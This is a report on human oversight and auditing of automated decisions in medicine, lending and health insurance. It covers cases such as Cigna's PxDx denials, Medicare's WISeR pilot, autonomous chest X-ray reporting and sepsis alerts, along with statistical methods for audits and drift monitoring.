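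Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, even though the model performed well alone, according to the account of earlier trials in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

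### Why rare errors are harder to catch

These experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in software it relied on. The flawed advice in Pakistan was wrong in half the cases, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice. Researchers have little choice but to use high error rates. The 44 doctors in Pakistan assessed 264 cases between them, so software that errs once in 200 cases would have produced about one error in the whole trial.

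A reviewer who checks 40 outputs a day from such software sees one error a week, or about 1 in 200 outputs. Suppose the reviewer becomes suspicious of 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If half the outputs are wrong, about 95% of these suspicions are justified. If 1 in 200 is wrong, only about 1 suspicion in 12 is. The reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in both situations, but in the second, they learn from experience to ignore their doubts. They may then start to miss errors that they would have caught in an experiment.

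Time pressure adds to the problem. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and few people who sign off software's work all day have that long. In practice, though, a doctor can question or examine the patient, and has more reason to be careful when someone could die. Reviewers may therefore exceed the detection rates found in experiments, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its own staff will even match them.

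### Helping reviewers, and testing them

One remedy is to tell reviewers which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

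The group with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be substantial or close to zero. The benefit also depends on whether the checking models detect the error. They may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has written into an answer but miss one that ChatGPT makes by itself, if they were trained on similar text and make the same mistakes.

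Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning has had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists received GPT-4's advice, including the errors it naturally made. Some saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation, some saw five ranked possibilities, and others saw step-by-step reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that those who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. An explanation is probably most useful if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as a shadow in a particular part of the scan.

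Reviewers can also commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again, more accurately. This shows that the chatbot helped, but not whether judging first made students better at rejecting bad advice. Testing that would require a second group that saw the AI's answer from the start.

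Even so, recording a first judgement is useful because it shows how often reviewers abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. But a doctor who diagnoses every patient before opening the AI's note has already done most of the work that the AI was supposed to save. A hospital could require a first judgement only for a random sample of cases or for the most dangerous conditions.

A hospital can also test its reviewers by inserting known errors into their ordinary queue. If it inserts 60 over several months and the reviewers catch 45, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. If they also found 30 real errors in the same period, there were probably around 40 in total, of which they missed about 10. Based on the confidence interval, the number missed could be anywhere from about 6 to 18.

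If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the estimated detection rate will be too high, so the best errors to plant are mistakes the software has actually made. The hospital must withdraw each planted error before it can affect a patient, whether or not the reviewer notices it. The hospital can also insert cases in which the output is known to be right and count how often reviewers wrongly change it. The planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert, since their suspicions are right more often.

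### From doctors to lenders

The medical trials fit a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to fall short on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative tasks, according to MIT Sloan (2024). They worked best where humans alone outperformed the AI alone.

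The benchmark in this analysis is strict, since a team can fail it by doing worse than the AI alone, even if it does better than the human alone. All the experiments also predate GPT-4o. But as AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and adding a person was least likely to help on tasks where the AI was better.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a lending experiment outside the laboratory, with real money at stake. It involved 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. Credit2B, a credit information firm, used a neural network to score close to 500,000 of their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. A random half of the lenders received a slider to raise or lower that limit, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information.

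Lenders with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than in the control group. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque private firms, which had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. A supplier may know from years of dealings that such a firm always pays after the harvest, but the model has no access to this information. For other borrowers, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk.

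Where lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse credit risk but larger future sales. Their adjustments were mistakes by the model's standard, but they may have accepted more risk to win business. An overseer who tracks only defaults would misjudge them. Costello and colleagues caution that the experiment was short and covered one kind of credit. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

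Other evidence from lending is broadly similar. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers who decide on small-business loans after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to quantify) and less when their interests differed from the lender's.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators improved on a highly accurate model by overriding a few well-chosen recommendations. Frequent disagreement with the model made decisions worse. When evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation, they did not override much more often, but they chose better cases, which helped them correct errors without spoiling more good decisions.

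Humans do not necessarily have an advantage in difficult cases. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but human underwriting did much worse on complex and risky ones. Banks often send such cases to a person. That makes sense if the person can find new information, such as whether a large contract is about to end, but much less sense if they only review the same data.

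The case for medical review is strongest when doctors can obtain information that the software did not collect. AMIE's reviewers, like Doctronic's, depended largely on what the software had collected, and AMIE's reviewers complained in interviews that they could not contact the patient directly. A doctor who can press on a painful abdomen or read last month's kidney results may find errors that rereading the file would not reveal. Gathering that information would take some of the time that review is meant to save. It also helps only if the doctor opens the file, which is doubtful when insurers' doctors sign off denials in bulk.

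## Insurance denials signed in seconds

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review such a refusal before the insurer issues it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months without opening the patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

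### How Cigna's PxDx process worked

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company listed certain tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. PxDx software compared the treatment and diagnosis on some claims with this list and marked mismatches for denial. A medical director, a doctor who rules on claims for the insurer, then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

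Cigna saved money by denying claims without anyone opening the file. Under the older procedure, a nurse screened each claim and a doctor reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so small bills were cheaper to pay than to deny. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials estimated that the company would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refused claim, probably less than a conventional review would have cost.

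The doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 denials, or 1.2 seconds each; at three minutes each, the denials would have taken 15,000 hours. Cigna did monitor the process, but the monthly scorecards ProPublica describes counted the cases each doctor cleared. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so a denial blocks payment rather than care. That limits the medical harm, though a patient who gets an unexpected bill may avoid the next test.

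Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who led PxDx's development, argued that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. A fixed list can work well if doctors check every entry carefully and nothing in a patient's file could change the decision. But two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. A reviewer who read his records could have seen why the doctor ordered the test.

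### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that Cigna had promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity but had let its PxDx software do it instead. Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions, because they were the ones using the software.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that defence in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the promise could not reasonably mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's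 doctors did.

The judge allowed three of the six plaintiffs to continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as a plan administrator, and two of those three to continue with a claim under California law. He dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. The other three could not challenge PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for them, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients can evidently find it hard to tell which process rejected their claim.

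In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Only one of the two remaining plaintiffs still had a claim under California law after the 2025 ruling.

The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments on that question by 29 October 2026. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

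### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool its subsidiary naviHealth developed to estimate how long patients will need post-acute care, such as a nursing home stay after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in 2023. Both patients had belonged to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people.

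According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements. They also allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. The court has not yet decided which account is right.

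Wrongly ending payment during a patient's nursing home stay can do more harm than refusing to pay for a blood test, because the family must find the money or take the patient home. A successful appeal months later can get the money refunded, but it can't make up for care the patient missed.

The surviving claims concern UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents, which state that clinical staff and physicians will make the decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In September 2025, the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first round of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases.

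In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification. By August, the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against claims for overpaid premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

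Both lawsuits depend heavily on who made the decision. They may reveal much about how the insurers work without establishing how many denials were wrong.

### Why appeals are a misleading audit

Appeals are a form of retrospective audit, but patients and their doctors choose which cases to submit. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, and patients appeal 20 of them and win 18. The overturn rate is 90%, but the error rate across all the denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if the 9,980 that weren't appealed were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

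More generally, let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If the appeal verdicts are correct, the error rate among all denials lies between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

The two limits on the error rate differ by 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. The overturn rate shifts both limits equally, so it doesn't narrow the range. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, the error rate could still be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

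ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a 2023 letter to Cigna, cited an overturn rate of about 80% for denials of prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of care in advance. She wrote that if Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates, PxDx would appear to be making customers pay for care that their insurance should cover. The figure is a good reason to investigate, but it came from a different kind of denial and cannot show how many unappealed PxDx denials were wrong.

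People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases, larger bills or more help from their doctors. Some win because they send documents the insurer didn't have the first time, and those wins are weak evidence that the original reviewer made a mistake with the information available.

Appeal decisions can also be wrong. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the denial about seven months after the test. If he had given up after the first appeal, his denial would have appeared in the statistics as correct.

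A random sample would answer the question much better. An auditor could draw 400 of the 10,000 denials and give the full files to independent clinicians. If they found 60 of the denials wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 19%. At 15 minutes per file, the audit would take 100 hours, about as long as Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000 denials.

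The clinicians should not know what the insurer decided, so the auditor would have to mix some approved claims in with the denied ones. The approved claims would also show how often the insurer pays for unnecessary care. For a system like PxDx, the auditor should take separate samples for the most common combinations of procedure and diagnosis, because one bad entry on the list produces the same wrong denial every time.

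### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing it more widely in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, will run through 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

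WISeR covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and steroid injections for back pain. Medicare has good reason to check them. Its average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the research organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. The pilot excludes emergency services and treatments that patients cannot safely wait for.

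CMS assigned one technology company to each state. A doctor can request approval before treatment or have the company review the claim afterwards, before Medicare pays. The company's software, which may use machine learning, compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. An appropriately licensed clinician must review every denial but need not review approvals. About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

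CMS pays the companies for money that Medicare doesn't spend. Their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", in the words of the Government Accountability Office, quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that the companies keep up to 25% of the savings and that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

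CMS also scores the companies on speed and accuracy, but a low score reduces their pay by only 5–10%. This figure comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of these records.

A simple example shows why this penalty may be too weak. Suppose a company keeps 25% of the savings on procedures that cost $1,000 each. It earns $250,000 from 1,000 justified denials. If it also issues wrongful denials and patients successfully appeal 5% of them, each wrongful denial earns it $237.50 on average. With a 10% pay cut, the company would lose money by adding a few dozen wrongful denials, but with more than about 117 it would earn more than by deciding correctly. In practice, the incentive to deny wrongly may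 be weaker, because doctors can resubmit requests and CMS can demand corrections.

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials, according to Hanson. It required a corrective action plan from Virtix, the company for Washington, which denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. EFF reports that Virtix and one other company together denied over 20,000 requests in that period. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high denial rate alone doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong.

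The evidence on delays is clearer. The companies were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours, but internal reports show that they often took longer, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio wrote that patients were crying in pain while they waited, and one doctor reported cases pending for more than six weeks. The delays harmed these patients whether or not the eventual decision was correct.

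The first study of the pilot's effects compared the six states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June, use of steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and use of the other covered services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers saw no significant change in services that did not require authorisation, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. They could not tell whether the care patients went without was wasteful or necessary.

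Auditing even a random sample of denials would answer only part of that question, because some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment to avoid the paperwork, so their patients have no denials to audit. Researchers would also have to follow similar patients inside and outside the six states and compare their pain, mobility and later treatment.

An internal planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possible additions to the pilot, according to EFF. Delays in these services could do much more damage than delays in the current ones, so before adding them, CMS should show that the companies can meet their deadlines for the services already covered. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains that Congress could end the pilot.

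### Can states enforce review by a clinician?

California already required a clinician to make these decisions when Cigna was using PxDx. Under section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code, no individual other than a competent licensed physician or health professional may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI and other software may not themselves deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

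The law also lets state regulators inspect these tools, but it sets no minimum review time. A denial letter carries a licensed doctor's name whether the doctor read the file for ten minutes or signed 50 letters at once, so a regulator who sees only the letter can't tell which happened. Cigna's 1.2-second figure became public because journalists obtained internal documents, and the judge relied on it when he let the claim under California law proceed. Without it, the plaintiffs would have had much less evidence that the doctors' review was a formality.

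Regulators could detect the worst cases without timing each review. The medical director who denied 121,000 claims in two months had about 40 working days. If she worked eight hours a day and did nothing else, she could have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each claim on average. A state could therefore require insurers to report how many denials each doctor signs and how many hours the doctor spends on reviews. This would catch bulk signing, but it could miss a doctor who reads difficult files carefully and signs the rest in batches. Inspectors would need a log of when the doctor opened each file and signed each decision to find that pattern.

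A doctor can't read a patient's history in two seconds, but taking five minutes doesn't prove that the doctor thought independently. Automation bias can affect slow reviewers too, and a doctor who must meet a minimum time can leave the file open while doing something else. Some denials, such as those for duplicate bills, need little time. Regulators would do better to use short review times to select denials for closer inspection, alongside a random sample, and to check how often doctors reject the software's recommendation.

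Judge Drozd acknowledged a drawback of such laws when he concluded that federal law on employee benefits does not override California's rule, because the rule regulates insurance. One effect of the rule, he reasoned, is that Californians can no longer get a lower premium by accepting decisions from anyone or anything other than a licensed professional.

State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds, even if an insurer processes the claims. California's law doesn't govern WISeR either, because it is a federal pilot. CMS could require the same information through its contracts. It already collects data on the companies' response times and decisions, but EFF's account of the records doesn't include how long clinicians spend reviewing a denial.

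## Hospital algorithms after deployment: chest X-rays and a sepsis alert

A hospital can audit an automated X-ray report much as an outside clinician can review an insurer's denial, because the image stays on file and a radiologist can read it months later. Software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is much harder to audit. If the warning works, doctors give antibiotics early and the predicted sepsis may never appear. Nobody can then check what would have happened to the patient without the antibiotics.

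### X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. In 2022, it became the first product for autonomous chest X-ray analysis to receive European class IIb certification, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra, a medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026.

The software reports only the images that it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. It therefore never diagnoses a disease by itself, and the dangerous error is clearing an image that shows disease. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes a three-stage rollout, much like Utah's phases for prescriptions. The software first analyses a hospital's old images, then drafts reports under supervision, and finally issues reports by itself.

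Hospitals have a strong reason to want AI to report normal chest X-rays autonomously. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that chest X-rays make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging and that the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. They cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Having a radiologist read every image is safer for patients whose images are read promptly, but a patient with lung cancer may be among those waiting.

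British hospitals cannot yet use ChestLink autonomously. Nash and colleagues explain that the UK's rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the report. Data protection law would also require a way for patients to opt out. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

### What the threshold trades away

These programs need a rule for deciding when an image is normal enough to clear. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* describes one for Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, another company's product. The software scores each image from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a "normality" score. If an image scores 8 for fluid around the lung and less for everything else, its normality is 92. That image would be cleared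 at a threshold of 90 but sent to a radiologist at a threshold of 95.

Raising the threshold increases sensitivity, which here means the share of abnormal images that the software leaves for a radiologist. It also lowers specificity, the share of normal images that the software clears. Nash and colleagues report that tools set up for autonomous use have reached sensitivities above 99%, with specificities between 28% and 67%. At 28%, radiologists still read almost three-quarters of the normal images.

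*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of ChestLink, used X-rays from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Two thoracic radiologists read every image without seeing the software's result, and a third settled disagreements. The software left 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images for a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Only one of the ten it missed was critical, with a faint sign of pneumonia. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, or 7.8% of all the examinations, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Among outpatients, the rate was 11.6% (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2023).

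The hospitals' ordinary radiology reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal images. That comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, because a radiologist may leave out an old rib fracture that has no bearing on the patient's complaint. For critical abnormalities, the gap was much narrower, with 99.8% for the software and 93.5% for the reports.

High sensitivity does not guarantee that a cleared image is normal. In the Danish study, ten of the 130 images the software cleared (7.7%) were abnormal. The share was this high because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays. If only 10% of patients had an abnormality and the software performed equally well, about 1 in 280 cleared images would be abnormal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, an evidence review from January 2026, puts the prevalence of disease in preventive chest X-rays at 1% to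 20%, so screening programmes are a safer place to start than emergency departments.

The mix of patients also determines how much work the software saves. The share of reports it takes over is roughly the share of normal images multiplied by the specificity. In a later UK evaluation of ChestLink, clinicians judged 37,048 of 82,761 X-rays normal, or 45%, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. With the Danish specificity of 28%, the software would handle about one in eight of those reports. Oxipit's website advertises savings of up to 40%. A Finnish test on 10,000 primary care X-rays found a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings, according to a 2022 Oxipit press release. At that specificity, the software could automate only about 36% of reports even if every patient were healthy.

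Other tools clear far more images. In Kumar, Patel and colleagues' *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (2024), a similar program cleared 346 of 458 normal images but missed two of 64 abnormal ones. It would have taken two-thirds of the images off the radiologists' list. But the test included only 64 abnormal images, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%.

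Results for one product may not hold for another from the same company. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* reports that ChestEye, which Oxipit built to detect abnormalities, found nothing in 93 of the 263 images that had findings. If a hospital let ChestEye clear X-rays on its own, many patients would go home with a mistaken report.

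### Auditing reports without a second reader

Radiology departments usually check their work through discrepancy audits, which compare a report with another reader's opinion. While radiologists still read every image, they also check the software without extra work, because any disagreement shows up in the two reports. Nash and colleagues point out that this comparison disappears when the software reports alone. Staff may then learn of a missed tumour only when the patient returns with symptoms.

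They propose that radiologists report a random selection of the images that the software has cleared. Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays a year at one hospital and is wrong about 1 in 280 of them, or about 36. A radiologist who reads a random 500 has about an 83% chance of finding at least one error, by the sampling formula given earlier. At two minutes per image, this takes about 17 hours a year, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. A hospital could start with a much larger sample and reduce it as evidence accumulates.

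The radiologist should not know which images the software has cleared, or automation bias may affect the audit as well. The hospital can hide this by mixing the sampled images into the ordinary worklist. Nash and colleagues recommend a similar mix because radiologists who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees need normal images to learn from. The audit can therefore also give radiologists and trainees practice with normal images.

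The hospital has to define "normal" before the audit starts. Nash and colleagues found no consensus on whether the word covers harmless chronic changes or the expected appearance of a chest after surgery. Without a definition, one auditor could count an old scar as a missed finding and another could ignore it, so the measured error rate would depend on who read the images.

A hospital can also use patients' later diagnoses to choose which X-rays to reread. Each year, it can search for patients diagnosed with lung cancer within 12 months of a cleared X-ray and have a radiologist check the original images for signs of the tumour. This finds serious mistakes with far less reading than a random sample, but it cannot measure the overall error rate because it leaves out patients whose disease is still undiagnosed.

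An audit identifies some patients too late to help them. Nash and colleagues' proposed workflow therefore lets the treating clinician request a radiologist's review of any X-ray the software has cleared. The clinician also has information that the software may not use. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

### When treatment hides a correct alert

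*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that over half of the US hospitals in a 2025 survey use electronic records from the company Epic. Epic also supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and can alert staff when the risk is high. A doctor still decides on treatment, so the alert isn't an autonomous medical decision. But the software alone selects which patients to flag, and staff may pay less attention to the others.

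In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, an independent test of Epic's model. The model missed most of the patients who developed sepsis, and its many alerts placed a heavy burden on staff. Hospitals had already adopted it widely. In 2022, Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, STAT reported. Local training should make the model fit each hospital's patients better, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weak evidence about the version running at another.

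The feedback problem affects any test of such a model after deployment. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The software alerts staff to 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Doctors respond with antibiotics and fluids, which prevent sepsis in half of the 60.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After early treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 70 |
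| Alerts followed by sepsis | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Sepsis cases with an earlier alert | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |

The alert has prevented 30 cases of sepsis, but the hospital's records make it look half as reliable as it is. If the treatment had worked for all 60 patients, every alert would look false. A safety officer who relied on these figures might turn off a useful system.

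Retraining on this misleading record can make the model worse. The 30 successfully treated patients enter the new training data as people with alarming vital signs who stayed well. Unless the developers account for treatment, the next version may underestimate the danger of those signs and stop alerting staff to similar patients. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, list this kind of feedback among the main ways clinical AI fails after deployment.

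Feedback can also make a poor alert look good. After an alert, doctors order more tests and may record mild cases of sepsis that they would otherwise have missed or called an infection. A model can also look more accurate than it is if it uses doctors' orders as data. If its risk score rises after someone orders antibiotics, it is predicting what the doctor already suspects. A hospital cannot tell whether its records overstate or understate the model's accuracy unless it knows how staff respond.

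One way around this is to run the model silently at first, calculating scores but showing them to nobody, so they cannot change treatment. The hospital can then compare the scores with what happens to patients under its usual care. This works for a few months before launch, but the results become outdated as patients and treatments change.

A hospital can measure the benefit directly with a randomised trial. It shows alerts for a random half of patients or wards and compares deaths in the two groups, without having to decide whether any single alert was right. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early trial of a different sepsis algorithm, in-hospital mortality was 9.0% with the algorithm and 21.3% without it. That result is encouraging for sepsis alerts in general, but it doesn't show whether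 Epic's reduces deaths.

Once doctors believe an alert works, many will refuse to withhold it from half their patients in a trial. A hospital can avoid this problem by turning the alert on in one ward after another, in random order. Every ward eventually gets the alert, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison group.

### Watching inputs and outputs

Audits and trials take time, so hospitals also need measurements that reveal trouble within days or weeks. The quickest is to monitor the inputs. Staff record what normal data look like when they install the system, such as patients' ages, the types of scanner and the share of missing laboratory results, and then compare new data with that baseline. Al-Horani and Tadesse recommend the population stability index, or PSI, for this comparison:

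PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of patients in group i at the baseline and qᵢ is the share now. They suggest investigating when the index exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2, but add that each institution must adjust these thresholds to its own patients and tolerance for risk. If inpatients rise from 30% to 45% of a hospital's X-rays, the index is 0.097, just below the threshold for investigation, although many hospitals would want to know about such a large change.

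Even a PSI above 0.2 shows only that the patients or the equipment have changed. The model may still perform well, and retraining has risks. Al-Horani and Tadesse warn that an imaging model can lose the ability to recognise rare tumour patterns when developers train it on new data. Staff should find out what changed before they modify the model.

Hospitals can also monitor the software's output, such as the share of X-rays it clears or the number of sepsis alerts per 100 patients. Output can drift even when the usual input measures look stable, for instance after a software update. Steady output is only weak evidence that a model still works well, because the model can keep flagging 10% of patients while increasingly flagging the wrong ones.

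### A control chart for slow changes

A single unusual week is often due to chance, while a small change that persists for months may mean that something is wrong. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects persistent changes by adding up small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here, x_t is the deviation from normal in week t, measured in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The allowance is usually set to half the size of the change the hospital wants to detect. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't mask a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h.

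Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, and its software normally clears 10% of them, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. From week 3, the software begins to clear slightly more. With k = 0.5, the chart develops as follows:

| Week | X-rays cleared | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.6% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.2% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 10.9% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
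| 5 | 11.4% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 10.8% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
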